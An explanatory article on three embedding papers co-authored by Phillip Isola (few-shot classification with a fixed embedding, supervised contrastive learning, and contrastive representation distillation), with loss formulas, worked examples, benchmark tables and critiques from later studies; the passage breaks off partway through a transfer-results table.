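# Phillip Isola on embeddings: few-shot learning, supervised contrastive learning and distillation

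## What an embedding is and what the three papers claim for it

Phillip Isola is an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He works on computer vision and machine learning, including representation learning, which trains a neural network to turn an image into a vector of numbers that is useful for tasks other than the one the network trained on. This vector is called the image's embedding. His homepage lists a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT, a postdoctoral post at Berkeley and a year as a visiting research scientist at OpenAI.

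Between October 2019 and April 2020, Isola and his co-authors posted three papers about embeddings. *Contrastive Representation Distillation* (Tian, Krishnan and Isola, 2019), posted in October and published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020, proposed CRD, a method for training a small "student" network to match the embeddings of a larger "teacher". *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020), posted in March and published at the computer vision conference ECCV that year, addresses few-shot classification, in which a model must tell n new classes apart given only k labelled examples of each. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020), posted in April and published at NeurIPS 2020, replaced the standard loss for training image classifiers with SupCon, a loss that compares images with one another.

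Isola is the last of three authors on the distillation paper and the last of five on the few-shot paper, a position that in this field usually goes to the senior researcher. On the SupCon paper he is sixth of nine and, according to a footnote, did the work while at Google Research. Yonglong Tian and Dilip Krishnan are co-authors of all three. The papers' claims are therefore the joint position of several people, and only Isola's lectures give his views alone.

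Readers often take the three papers together as one argument that the quality of a general embedding decides how well a model does on new tasks. Checking this interpretation requires knowing what each paper trains and which loss it uses.

### From a photograph to a class

In most of their few-shot tests, Tian and colleagues use images 84 pixels on each side. A colour photograph of a goat at that size enters the network as 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 numbers. The encoder is the part of the network that turns these numbers into an embedding. In the few-shot paper it is usually a ResNet-12, which has four blocks of three convolutional layers each. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the picture and records how strongly each filter responds at each spot. Filters in the early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and filters in the deep layers to things like dogs' faces.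 The last block has 640 filters, and averaging each one's response over the whole picture gives an embedding of 640 numbers.

A linear classifier takes the embedding as input. For each class, it has a constant and one weight per entry of the embedding, and the class's score is the weighted sum of the entries plus the constant. With a 640-entry embedding, five classes need 5 × 640 weights and five constants, a total of 3,205 parameters, while the encoder has millions.

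Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the embedding has only two entries, (0.6, 0.8). Let the weights be (3, 0.25) for "goat", (1, 0.5) for "horse" and (−4, 3) for "aeroplane", with all constants zero. The scores come out as 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total, which gives 0.665 for goat, 0.245 for horse and 0.090 for aeroplane. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the right class received:

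$$L_{CE} = -\log p_y, \qquad p_c = \frac{\exp(s_c)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)}$$

Here $s_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $y$ is the correct class. The picture shows a goat, so the loss is −log 0.665 = 0.41. If it had shown an aeroplane, the loss would have been 2.41. Ordinary supervised training adjusts the encoder and the classifier together until the average loss over the training images is low. Fitting only the linear classifier with the same loss is logistic regression.

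### Transfer with a fixed or a fine-tuned encoder

Transfer means using what a network learned on one dataset or task for another. In a lecture for MIT's deep learning course in autumn 2024, Isola gave the example of a music service that trains a large network to recognise the genre of a song. A year later, the company wants to predict which songs a listener will like, without paying for the training again. It can keep the encoder unchanged and train only a new classifier on top, so the new task uses a fixed embedding. Or it can fine-tune the encoder, which means starting from the old weights and continuing to train them on the new data.

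A test with a fixed embedding measures the embedding itself, because no classifier on top can recover information that the encoder has discarded. Fine-tuning can change the encoder to keep that information, so a test with fine-tuning measures how good the encoder is as a starting point. The distinction is less sharp in practice. Sara Beery, who taught the course's lectures on transfer, said that when the old and new inputs are of the same type, such as images, much of the network stays the same even after fine-tuning, especially in the early layers.

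The few-shot and distillation papers test transfer by fitting a linear classifier to a fixed embedding. In the SupCon paper, Khosla and colleagues use this method to measure accuracy on ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs they train on. But they fine-tune the encoder to test transfer to other datasets, so their transfer scores are not directly comparable with those from the other two papers.

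### The contrastive loss

Cross-entropy scores an embedding through a classifier, while a contrastive loss scores embeddings directly, by which of them lie near each other. A contrastive loss compares an example, called the anchor, with a positive, which should lie near it, and one or more negatives, which should lie far from it. In Beery's lecture on the subject, the anchor is a picture of a horse, the positive is another horse and the negative is a monkey.

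With one positive per anchor, the loss that Khosla and colleagues take as their starting point is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j / \tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a / \tau)}$$

where $z_i$ is the anchor's vector, $z_j$ the positive's, and the sum runs over the positive and all the negatives. All vectors have length 1, so the dot product measures similarity on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The number $\tau$ is the temperature.

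Contrastive learning doesn't need class labels. The usual method makes two randomly altered copies of every image in a batch, for instance by cropping and recolouring. The two copies of an image are each other's positives, and all copies of other images are negatives, so in a batch of N images each anchor has one positive and 2N − 2 negatives. SupCon instead uses labels to pick the positives.

The formula is again cross-entropy, and the course slides on MIT OpenCourseWare label it as such. The candidates serve as the classes, their similarities to the anchor as the scores, and the positive as the correct class.

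Temperature sets how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. If the positive has similarity 0.8 to the anchor and two negatives have 0.5 and 0.1, then at a temperature of 1 the positive gets a share of 0.447 and the loss is 0.81, even though the order is already right. At 0.1, the temperature used for all of the SupCon paper's results, the share is 0.952 and the loss is 0.05. If the positive and the nearer negative trade places, the wrong image is closest, and the loss rises to 1.11 at temperature 1 and 3.05 at temperature 0.1. A low temperature therefore gives a high loss when the order is wrong and almost none when it is right. It also concentrates the penalty on the nearest negatives. In the original order, the negative at 0.5 weighs about 1.5 times as much as the one at 0.1 when the temperature is 1, and about 55 times as much when it is 0.1.

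Such a loss should also suit a linear classifier. Vectors of length 1 all lie on the surface of a sphere (a hypersphere, in many dimensions). If the members of a class form a tight cluster there, a flat plane can cut the cluster off like a cap, and a linear classifier separates classes with such planes.

### The distillation loss

Knowledge distillation (KD), in the form that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues gave it in 2015, trains a student network on two targets at once: the true labels and the output probabilities of a teacher. Tian and colleagues, in the distillation paper, write the loss as follows (with $s$ here for the scores):

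$$L_{KD} = (1-\alpha)\,H(y, p^S) + \alpha \rho^2 H\big(\sigma(s^T/\rho),\ \sigma(s^S/\rho)\big)$$

Here $H(p,q) = -\sum_c p_c \log q_c$ is the cross-entropy between two sets of probabilities, $\sigma$ is the softmax, $p^S$ are the student's ordinary probabilities, and $s^T$ and $s^S$ are the teacher's and student's scores. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two targets. The temperature $\rho$ softens both sets of probabilities, which weakens the gradients, and the factor $\rho^2$ compensates for this.

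Softening matters because a good teacher gives nearly all the probability to one class. Suppose its scores for the photograph are 6 for goat, 3 for horse and 0 for aeroplane. The unsoftened probabilities are 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002, which leaves almost no gap between horse and aeroplane. Dividing the scores by $\rho$ = 3 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These show more clearly that the teacher rates a goat as more like a horse than an aeroplane, information that the label "goat" lacks. Tian and colleagues use nearly this example in the few-shot paper to explain why distillation helps.

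One student might give exactly the teacher's scores, while another gives 6 for goat, 0 for horse and 3 for aeroplane. Both assign goat a probability of 0.950, so the label term is 0.05 for each. But the softened term is 0.83 for the first student and 0.99 for the second, and multiplying by $\rho^2$ = 9 widens the difference to about 1.4. The first student's 0.83 is the lowest possible value because it equals the entropy (the remaining uncertainty) of the teacher's softened probabilities.

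Two networks can output the same class probabilities and still arrange their embeddings differently, so "Contrastive Representation Distillation" (CRD) applies a contrastive loss to the embeddings of the teacher and student.

### How Isola describes a good representation

In the 2024 lecture Isola listed several properties one might want in a representation. It should be compact, both to save memory and because simpler descriptions may generalise better. It should be sufficient, meaning that it keeps what the tasks of interest need. It might also separate the factors of variation in the data into independent dimensions, and people might be able to interpret it. His underlying, practical test was whether a representation makes later problems easy to solve. His example was the Fourier transform, which turns convolution, a laborious operation, into multiplication.

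Isola was quoting the *Deep Learning* textbook by Ian Goodfellow and co-authors when he read out a similar and often repeated line, that a good representation is one that makes subsequent learning easier. Beery also credited Goodfellow when she quoted it in the next lecture.

Isola also told the class that he sees deep learning as a way to learn from little data, after first training on a massive amount of it. The idea behind the few-shot paper is similar. But he cautioned that every representation is good at some things and bad at others. His example was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short vector and then reconstructs the input from it, trained on pictures of coloured triangles, circles and squares. At each layer he checked whether a picture's nearest neighbour had the same shape, and whether it had the same colour. In deeper layers, the neighbours matched better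 on shape and worse on colour. Colour is already explicit in raw pixels, and it became less explicit in the later layers.

If so, an embedding's quality can be judged only relative to a set of tasks, not as a single number. When a student asked what guarantees that training on one task helps with another, Isola said that it generally works better than people had expected and that the theory is very much an open question.

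### Three claims in place of one

The sentence "a good embedding decides how well a model does on new tasks" runs together three claims that need different experiments:

- (a) A fixed good embedding with a simple classifier is enough for a new task.
- (b) An objective that does better on the training task gives an embedding that transfers better.
- (c) A student that copies a teacher's embedding also gains its ability to transfer.

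Claim (a) comes from the few-shot paper. Tian and colleagues write that a linear model can generalise well as long as it has a good representation of the data, and they call embeddings the most critical factor in few-shot performance. The competing approach is meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. A fair test uses the same encoder architecture and training images for both approaches, and lets only the meta-learning method adapt more than a linear classifier.

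A reader might infer claim (b) from the SupCon paper, whose new loss competes with cross-entropy on ImageNet. Khosla and colleagues do not assert it, and they leave the connection between training objective and transfer to future work. Testing the claim requires training the same architecture on the same data with different losses, then measuring accuracy on both the training task and other datasets.

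Claim (c) comes from the distillation paper, where Tian and colleagues say that a primary goal of representation learning is to learn knowledge that transfers to unseen tasks and datasets. They train a student on one set of images, freeze its encoder, and fit a linear classifier to images from another set. The natural comparisons are with the same student trained without a teacher, and with the teacher itself. If the student copies its ability to transfer from the teacher, it should do nearly as well as the teacher on the new images, but there is no reason to expect it to do better.

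## Few-shot classification with a fixed embedding and a linear classifier

The evidence for claim (a), that a fixed embedding and a simple classifier are enough for a new task, comes from few-shot classification. An n-way k-shot task has n classes with k labelled images each. These labelled images are the support set, and the model must then label other images from the same classes, called the query set. A 5-way 1-shot task has five labelled images, and guessing gets 20% of the queries right. Scores vary a lot from task to task, so researchers average over many. On miniImageNet, a standard benchmark, Tian and colleagues averaged over 1,000 random tasks per run and reported the median of three runs.

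miniImageNet has 100 ImageNet classes with 600 images each. Models train on 64 of the classes, researchers tune their settings on another 16, and the test tasks use the remaining 20. tieredImageNet has 608 classes and keeps whole categories apart, so its test classes are less like its training classes. CIFAR-FS and FC100 both divide up the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs. CIFAR-FS splits them at random and FC100 by category.

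Before 2020, most methods for these benchmarks used meta-learning, which trains a model on imitation few-shot tasks drawn from the training classes. MAML (2017) learns starting weights that a few gradient steps on a support set can greatly improve. Prototypical Networks (2017) average each class's support embeddings into a prototype and assign each query to the class with the nearest prototype. MetaOptNet (2019) fits a support vector machine, a kind of linear classifier, in each imitation task and trains the encoder so that this classifier does well on the queries.

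### Merged training and logistic regression

Tian and colleagues do without the imitation tasks. They merge all the training tasks into one classification problem, which on miniImageNet means telling 64 classes apart, and train the encoder on it with cross-entropy. Then they discard the final layer and freeze the rest. For each new task they scale the support embeddings to length 1 and fit a logistic regression from scratch:

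$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \sum_{t=1}^{nk} -\log p_{y_t}(W \hat z_t + b) + R(W, b)$$

Here $\hat z_t$ is the scaled embedding of the t-th support image, $y_t$ is its class, and $R$ is a penalty that keeps the weights small. To give the classifier more training examples, they also turn each support image into five randomly altered copies.

In a 5-way 1-shot task, fitting the linear classifier sets only 3,205 parameters, while the frozen ResNet-12 has about 12.4 million, according to *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification* (2026). Even 3,205 seems like far too many to fit from five photographs. Farina, Mancini and colleagues (2025) raise this objection for large vision-language models in *Rethinking Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Two Stages*, calling the recipe "old-school" and impractical when each class has only a handful of examples.

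However, the penalty removes most of that freedom. With the usual squared penalty, the best weights for a class are a linear combination of the support embeddings, with positive coefficients for the class's own examples and negative ones for the rest, so they have no component perpendicular to all of those embeddings. A class's score for a query depends only on a constant and on how similar the query is to each of the five support images. If those five are all equally similar to one another, the classifier picks the class of the support image nearest to the query.

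Tian and colleagues observed that with one example per class and embeddings of length 1, logistic regression did about as well as a nearest-neighbour classifier. With five examples per class it did much better, since it could then use the differences among examples of the same class.

### Results against meta-learning

The table shows the percentage accuracies that Tian and colleagues report for 5-way tasks, all using a ResNet-12. "Plain" is the method described so far. The last column adds self-distillation, in which a second network of the same architecture learns partly from the first one's output probabilities.

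| Benchmark | Shots | MetaOptNet | Plain | With self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 1 | 62.64 | 62.02 | 64.82 |
| miniImageNet | 5 | 78.63 | 79.64 | 82.14 |
| tieredImageNet | 1 | 65.99 | 69.74 | 71.52 |
| tieredImageNet | 5 | 81.56 | 84.41 | 86.03 |
| CIFAR-FS | 1 | 72.6 | 71.5 | 73.9 |
| CIFAR-FS | 5 | 84.3 | 86.0 | 86.9 |
| FC100 | 1 | 41.1 | 42.6 | 44.6 |
| FC100 | 5 | 55.5 | 59.1 | 60.9 |

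The paper's wording is stronger than these numbers support. In the introduction, Tian and colleagues write that a linear model on a pre-trained embedding outperforms all other meta-learning algorithms, "often by large margins". But at one shot, the plain version trails MetaOptNet on both miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, and on CIFAR-FS it also trails Prototypical Networks, which scored 72.2. The confidence intervals overlap, so it is fair to call the results a tie, and in the results section Tian and colleagues call the plain version and MetaOptNet comparable on miniImageNet.

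They also write that the plain version beats all previous work on tieredImageNet by at least 3%. This is true at one shot, but at five shots the plain version scored 84.41%, below the 85.55% of an earlier method that fine-tuned a larger network. The paper's ablation table gives 85.23% for the plain version, which is still lower. With self-distillation, the method leads on all four benchmarks at both shot counts, beating the best earlier scores by about 2.9 points on average.

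The comparison on miniImageNet also mixes encoders. It includes Prototypical Networks only with a small four-layer network, where they score 49.42% with one shot and 68.20% with five. *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification* lists them with a ResNet-12 at 62.29% and 79.46%, level with the plain version. Most of the apparent gap therefore came from the encoder. When Tian and colleagues used their own method with a four-layer network, it scored 55.25% with one shot, 0.03 points above the best rival with that network, and 71.56% with five, below another rival's 72.34%. These results support their view that the embedding is the most critical factor, but weaken the case that merged training produces a better embedding than meta-learning.

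Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran a better-controlled comparison in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*. They trained ResNet-12 encoders on miniImageNet by different methods, froze them, and fitted the same logistic regression to each on 5-way 5-shot tasks from nine other datasets. The encoder trained with plain cross-entropy averaged 67.14%, MetaOptNet's 66.03% and Prototypical Networks' 64.46%, so merged training won by one to three points. But FEAT, which starts from a classification-trained encoder and then meta-learns, reached 69.21%, so meta-learning can still improve results after classification training. The best ResNet-12 in the comparison, at 70.01%, came from IER, which adds self-supervised objectives to classification training and uses no meta-learning. *Label Hallucination for Few-Shot Classification* (2021) combines these lines of work by using the merged training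 of Tian and colleagues as its first stage, with IER as one of the ways to improve the embedding.

### What the accuracy depends on

The classifier matters more than the phrase "a good embedding is all you need" implies. On the same miniImageNet encoder, a nearest-neighbour classifier with unscaled embeddings reached 56.29% accuracy at one shot and 69.96% at five. Logistic regression raised this to 58.74% and 78.31%, scaling the embeddings to length 1 raised it to 61.56% and 79.27%, and the altered copies added a few tenths of a point. The gain from switching to logistic regression, more than eight points at five shots, was about three times the gain from self-distillation.

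Merging the tasks also improves accuracy. Tian and colleagues scored 62.02% at one shot on miniImageNet with merged training, compared with 58.53% for a multi-task version that had one shared encoder and a separate output layer for each task. With separate output layers, the loss does not require the encoder to distinguish between classes from different tasks. Merging works on these benchmarks because the classes are mutually exclusive, so N tasks of K classes each can be combined into a single problem with NK classes. Tian and colleagues therefore state that their work does not negate progress in meta-learning, which covers much more than few-shot classification, and that methods like MAML may still be preferable elsewhere, for instance in reinforcement learning.

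The training labels mattered less. Tian and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on miniImageNet's training images with two contrastive methods that use no labels, MoCo and CMC. At five shots these scored 73.04% and 73.87%, against 73.81% for a ResNet-50 trained with labels. At one shot they scored 54.19% and 56.10%, against 57.56%. The paper's abstract presents self-supervised embeddings as part of a baseline that outperforms the state of the art, but these scores do not support that claim for self-supervised embeddings, since the better method scored 6.5 points below MetaOptNet at one shot. The supervised ResNet-50 also scored well below the much smaller ResNet-12, so the comparison shows the effect of labels only for one rather poor encoder.

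### Self-distillation

Tian and colleagues self-distil by training a new ResNet-12 on the same merged training set. The distillation loss gives equal weight to the true labels and the first network's output probabilities. Unlike CRD, it does not compare embeddings directly. The new network can then teach a third, and so on. Accuracy rose for the first two or three generations and then fell, but it fell less when the embeddings had length 1. They used the validation classes to choose which generation to report, which was the first for tieredImageNet and the second for the other three benchmarks.

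The gains from self-distillation range from 0.9 to 2.8 points with a ResNet-12. With the four-layer network on miniImageNet, they shrink to 0.63 points at one shot and 0.09 at five. On Meta-Dataset, a collection of ten image datasets, Tian and colleagues trained only on ImageNet classes, and self-distillation raised the mean accuracy of logistic regression only from 68.02% to 68.28%. It helped on ImageNet, birds, textures, fungi and everyday scenes, but hurt on handwritten characters, aircraft, sketches, flowers and traffic signs.

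Tian and colleagues attribute the benefit of distillation to the class similarities in the teacher's probabilities. These are similarities among the training classes, so they should help most when the new classes are of the same sort. The Meta-Dataset results roughly fit this, although flowers are an exception.

### The same-domain objection

The test classes in miniImageNet are new, but their images resemble those used in training. For example, a model may train on one kind of bird and be tested on another. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026) argue in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* that this defeats the purpose of the benchmark, because people who lack labelled images of a rare thing usually also lack thousands of labelled images of similar things.

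They measured the effect on eight datasets of natural photographs, handwriting, historical symbols, music notation and medical scans. Pre-training on other classes of the same dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 points over no pre-training, compared with 23.75 points for pre-training on a different dataset. By this measure, the usual protocol overstates results by 9.66 points.

The gap was much smaller on the two benchmarks that Tian and colleagues also used, at 2.02 points on miniImageNet and 2.98 on CIFAR-FS. The large average comes mostly from the handwriting, symbols and notation datasets, where same-dataset pre-training gained 37 to 46 points. But the small gap on miniImageNet may understate the problem. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues shrank every image to 40 × 40 pixels, and even same-dataset pre-training gained only 9.97 points on miniImageNet. A stronger encoder could lose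 more when the domain changes.

They tested Matching Networks, Prototypical Networks and Relation Networks, which all classify a query by comparing it with the support examples, but they did not test logistic regression on a fixed embedding. Their objection therefore applies to the benchmarks. The methods that Tian and colleagues compared with their own were also trained on classes from the same datasets, so inflated scores would not necessarily change the ranking. But inflated scores do make it risky to generalise from miniImageNet to new tasks in general.

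Tian and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 712 ImageNet classes and tested it on all ten datasets in Meta-Dataset. On each dataset, they compared it with the best earlier result from seven methods and three architectures, which is a tougher standard than any single method. The fixed embedding with logistic regression averaged 68.02%, against 60.94% for the best earlier results, and scored higher on nine of the ten datasets. On traffic signs it scored 77.51% against 66.79%. The exception was aircraft, where it scored 63.12% against 68.69%.

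An embedding can beat earlier methods on a domain far from its training data and still do poorly there. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, the ImageNet embedding scored 64.92%, narrowly ahead of the earlier best. Luo and colleagues point out that a simple Prototypical Network trained on other Omniglot characters makes almost no errors. They also found that, beyond a certain point, adding ImageNet training data increased the error on Omniglot and on a set of skin images.

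### Whether to freeze the encoder

Tian and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on a few images makes performance worse. Their evidence was that a frozen wide ResNet got 61.1% at one shot on miniImageNet, while an earlier paper got 57.73% by fine-tuning the same architecture. But the two encoders were trained separately.

Luo and colleagues found the opposite when they kept the encoder the same. On the nine datasets other than ImageNet, fine-tuning raised the cross-entropy encoder from 67.14% to 74.89%. It also nearly erased the differences between training methods, with MetaOptNet's encoder reaching 74.96% and Prototypical Networks' 74.23%. Luo and colleagues credit much of this to choosing separate learning rates for the encoder and the linear layer, and the encoder's rate was usually far smaller. Earlier studies had typically used one rate for both.

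The advantage was small on 5-way tasks with one or five shots whose classes came from ImageNet, and it grew with more classes, more examples or a more distant domain. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues saw the same pattern. Fine-tuning on the support set added 7.69 points on average after pre-training on a different dataset. After pre-training on the same dataset, it added only 1.37 points on average and slightly lowered accuracy at one shot. So claim (a) is best supported on benchmarks like miniImageNet, where freezing the embedding loses little accuracy. On distant tasks a fixed embedding is less accurate than a fine-tuned one, although fine-tuning takes much more computation for every new task.

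### More classes in training

Changing how the encoder is trained can matter more than fine-tuning it. Using logistic regression on a frozen encoder, Luo and colleagues got 79.57% accuracy with a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 12 points above the ResNet-12 trained on miniImageNet. When they varied the amount of ImageNet data, adding images per class soon stopped helping, but adding classes kept reducing the error, following a power law. For cross-entropy training, the correlation between the logarithms of class count and error was −0.999.

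When Tian and colleagues added FC100's 20 validation classes to its 60 training classes, the plain version's one-shot accuracy rose from 42.6% to 49.5%. On CIFAR-FS, going from 64 to 80 classes added only 1.6 points. The difference suggests that the choice of added classes also matters.

Tomer Galanti, András György and Marcus Hutter have a theory of why the number of classes should matter, which the course page *Pre-Training · Few-Shot Learning · Neural Collapse* (2026) outlines. They treat training and test classes as random draws from one population of classes. The error of a nearest-centre classifier on new classes then depends on how widely each class scatters relative to the distance between class centres. For two classes with centres $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2, \sigma_2^2$, the measure is

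$$V = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{2\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}$$

Training makes $V$ small for the training images. $V$ must then also be small for unseen images of the same classes, which requires enough training images, and for unseen classes, which requires enough training classes. The same-domain objection applies to the theory's assumption that all classes come from a single population, because Omniglot characters can hardly be treated as samples from the population that produced ImageNet's classes.

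### Off-the-shelf embeddings

Researchers now often download a pretrained encoder instead of training one for the benchmark. Logistic regression on the embeddings from such encoders remains hard to beat. *Knowledge Fermentation* (2026) introduces a new classifier for frozen embeddings and compares it with others in 248 configurations with at least two shots. The new classifier beats logistic regression by 0.85 points on average, and by 2.12 on embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

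Karnes and Yilmaz (2026), in *Rethinking the Good Enough Embedding for Easy Few-Shot Learning*, return to the question in the title of Tian and colleagues' paper. They use frozen features from DINOv2-L, a large encoder that Meta trained without labels, and search for the best layer to take them from. They then compress the features with principal and independent component analysis and classify with nearest neighbours. No step on the new task uses gradients. One-shot accuracy is 91.35% on CIFAR-FS and 56.01% on FC100, compared with 73.9% and 44.6% for the self-distilled ResNet-12. They also report 96.51% on miniImageNet and 94.96% on tieredImageNet.

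These scores show how well a fixed embedding and a very simple classifier can perform, but they are weak evidence about unfamiliar classes. Meta assembled DINOv2's training images partly from ImageNet, the source of the test classes in miniImageNet and tieredImageNet. The encoder has very probably seen images of those classes, though without their names, so the same-domain objection is stronger than it was in 2020. Both CIFAR sets consist of CIFAR-100 images, and DINOv2 was not trained on either benchmark's split, so the 35-point gap between them probably reflects how similar the classes within an FC100 task are.

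Karnes and Yilmaz start from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Isola proposed in a 2024 position paper. According to the hypothesis, as networks grow and train on more data and more tasks, their embeddings become more alike in which inputs they place close together, even between vision and language models. The proposed endpoint is a shared model of the world behind the data. If so, one good embedding should serve many tasks. But the reported scores come from a single encoder, DINOv2, which could do this well whether or not other networks arrive at the same embedding.

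## Supervised contrastive learning

Claim (b) is that an objective with better results on the training task also gives an embedding that transfers better. SupCon can test this because Khosla and colleagues changed the loss but kept the encoder architecture and the training images. SupCon treats two photographs of goats as positives, while self-supervised training would push them apart.

### The training pipeline

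As in self-supervised training, every image in a batch yields two altered copies, or views. The encoder turns each view into an embedding of 2,048 numbers, scaled to length 1. A small projection network then maps the embedding to 128 numbers, also scaled to length 1, and the loss compares these 128-number vectors. After training, Khosla and colleagues discard the projection network, freeze the encoder and fit a linear classifier to the 2,048-number embedding with cross-entropy. The finished model has the same number of parameters as an ordinary classifier with the same encoder.

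An anchor's positives are the other view of the same image and both views of every other image of its class in the batch. With 6,144 images per batch and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each anchor has about 13 positives. When Khosla and colleagues capped the number of positives, a ResNet-50 reached 69.3% accuracy on ImageNet with one, 76.6% with three, 78.0% with five and 78.5% with no cap. The one-positive version is equivalent to SimCLR, a self-supervised method from 2020.

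### Two ways to combine the positives

The contrastive loss with one positive does not settle how to combine several. Let $q_a$ be the share that example $a$ receives when the anchor $z_i$ is compared with everything else in the batch, and let $P$ be the set of positives. The average over positives can go outside the logarithm or inside it:

$$q_a = \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}{\sum_{b \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_b/\tau)}, \qquad L_{out} = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \log q_p, \qquad L_{in} = -\log\Big(\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} q_p\Big)$$

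Suppose an anchor has one positive at similarity 0.9, another at 0.1 and a single negative at 0, with a temperature of 0.1. Their softmax shares are 0.99954, 0.00034 and 0.00012. $L_{out}$ averages the two positives' losses, 0.0005 and 8.0005, to give 4.00. $L_{in}$ is the negative logarithm of the positives' average share, which is about one half, so it equals 0.69. With two positives, neither loss can fall below log 2, or about 0.69, so $L_{in}$ is already almost at its minimum.

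The gradients show the same difference. Both losses have a gradient of the form

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big[\sum_{p \in P} (q_p - x_p)\, z_p + \sum_{n \notin P} q_n z_n\Big]$$

where $x_p$ is $1/|P|$ for $L_{out}$, and for $L_{in}$ it is the positive's share among the positives alone. Training moves the anchor against the gradient, so a negative coefficient pulls it towards an example and a positive coefficient pushes it away. Under $L_{out}$ the distant positive has a coefficient of −5.0 and the near one +5.0. The anchor moves towards the distant positive even at the expense of the near one, and this continues until the two have equal shares. Under $L_{in}$ the distant positive's coefficient is about −0.0000004. One close positive is nearly enough, and the loss all but ignores the other.

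A ResNet-50 reached 78.7% accuracy on ImageNet when trained with $L_{out}$ and 67.4% when trained with $L_{in}$. Khosla and colleagues conjecture that the gap is due to the gradient. They use $L_{out}$ for everything else, so "SupCon" means $L_{out}$.

Khosla and colleagues also offer an argument from Jensen's inequality, which deserves less weight. In the conference version, they had the inequality backwards and remarked that it might tempt one to prefer $L_{in}$. They later corrected the sign, since $L_{in}$ is never larger than $L_{out}$, and cited the inequality in favour of $L_{out}$, although the experiment was the same in both versions.

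$L_{in}$ can still be useful when combined with another loss. *Supervision Accelerates Pre-training in Contrastive Semi-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (Assran, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) added a loss of this form to SimCLR, using labels for only 10% of ImageNet's images. The combination matched SimCLR's best top-5 accuracy with 44% of the computation. After fine-tuning, it also transferred better than SimCLR alone to all three datasets tested.

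### Why hard examples dominate

A hard positive lies far from the anchor, and a hard negative lies close to it. Older contrastive methods such as the triplet loss, which compares an anchor with one positive and one negative, usually need a separate search for hard examples. Khosla and colleagues show that SupCon automatically gives hard examples more weight because it scales vectors to length 1.

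Lengthening the anchor's vector before it is scaled to unit length doesn't change the result, so the part of the gradient that points along the anchor disappears. For an example at similarity $s$, the remaining part has length $\sqrt{1-s^2}$, which is 0.995 at a similarity of 0.1, 0.44 at 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99. In the worked example, the pull towards the distant positive stays at about 5.0, while the push away from the near one shrinks to 2.2.

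The share $q_n$ also matters for negatives, and the low temperature concentrates it on the nearest ones. Large batches help partly because they are more likely to contain hard examples.

### Accuracy, robustness and cost

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with SupCon scores 78.7%, against 78.2% for cross-entropy with the same augmentation (the recipe for altering images). With a ResNet-200, the scores are 81.4% and 80.9%. The abstract gives the ResNet-200 margin as 0.8 points because it uses an earlier published cross-entropy score of 80.6%, but Khosla and colleagues got 80.9% when they trained the cross-entropy model themselves. Augmentation matters about as much as the loss, since cross-entropy with CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another, reaches 78.6% with a ResNet-50. SupCon also scored higher than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 (96.0% against 95.0%) and CIFAR-100 (76.5% against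 75.3%).

SupCon also did slightly better on ImageNet-C, a set of test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Its mean corruption error, on a scale where the older network AlexNet scores 100, was 67.2 against 68.6 with a ResNet-50 and 50.6 against 52.4 with a ResNet-200.

At the highest severity of corruption, the ResNet-200 was less well calibrated with SupCon than with cross-entropy, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy less closely. Its calibration error was 0.103 with SupCon and 0.052 with cross-entropy. These figures, from a table in the supplement, contradict the caption beside them, which says that calibration error rises with corruption under cross-entropy but not under SupCon. According to the change log, calibration deteriorated because the models were tuned more heavily.

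When Khosla and colleagues varied the augmentation, optimiser and learning rate one at a time, accuracy varied less with supervised contrastive learning than with cross-entropy. Supervised contrastive accuracy still ranged from 76.1% to 78.7% across combinations of optimisers for the encoder and the linear classifier.

The NeurIPS reviewers of Khosla and colleagues' paper were mainly worried about how much computation SupCon needs. Using two views of each image doubles the work for each batch, and the ResNet-200 trained for 700 epochs (passes through the data), while one reviewer said 200 was normal for supervised training. But more computation did not help cross-entropy. Doubling its batch size to 12,288 gave 77.5% accuracy, and training for 1,400 epochs gave 77.0%. A version of SupCon that needs fewer resources keeps 8,192 earlier vectors in memory for comparison. With batches of only 256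 images on eight GPUs, it reached 79.1%, above the main result.

### Transfer to twelve datasets

The first version of the paper, in April 2020, had no transfer experiments. Khosla and colleagues added them in October. They fine-tuned encoders trained on ImageNet on 12 other datasets of natural images, with these results in per cent:

| Dataset | SimCLR, ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy, ResNet-50 | SupCon, ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy, ResNet-200 | SupCon, ResNet-200 |
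|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 88.20 | 87.38 | 87.23 | 89.36 | 88.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.70 | 96.50 | 97.42 | 97.96 | 98.28 |
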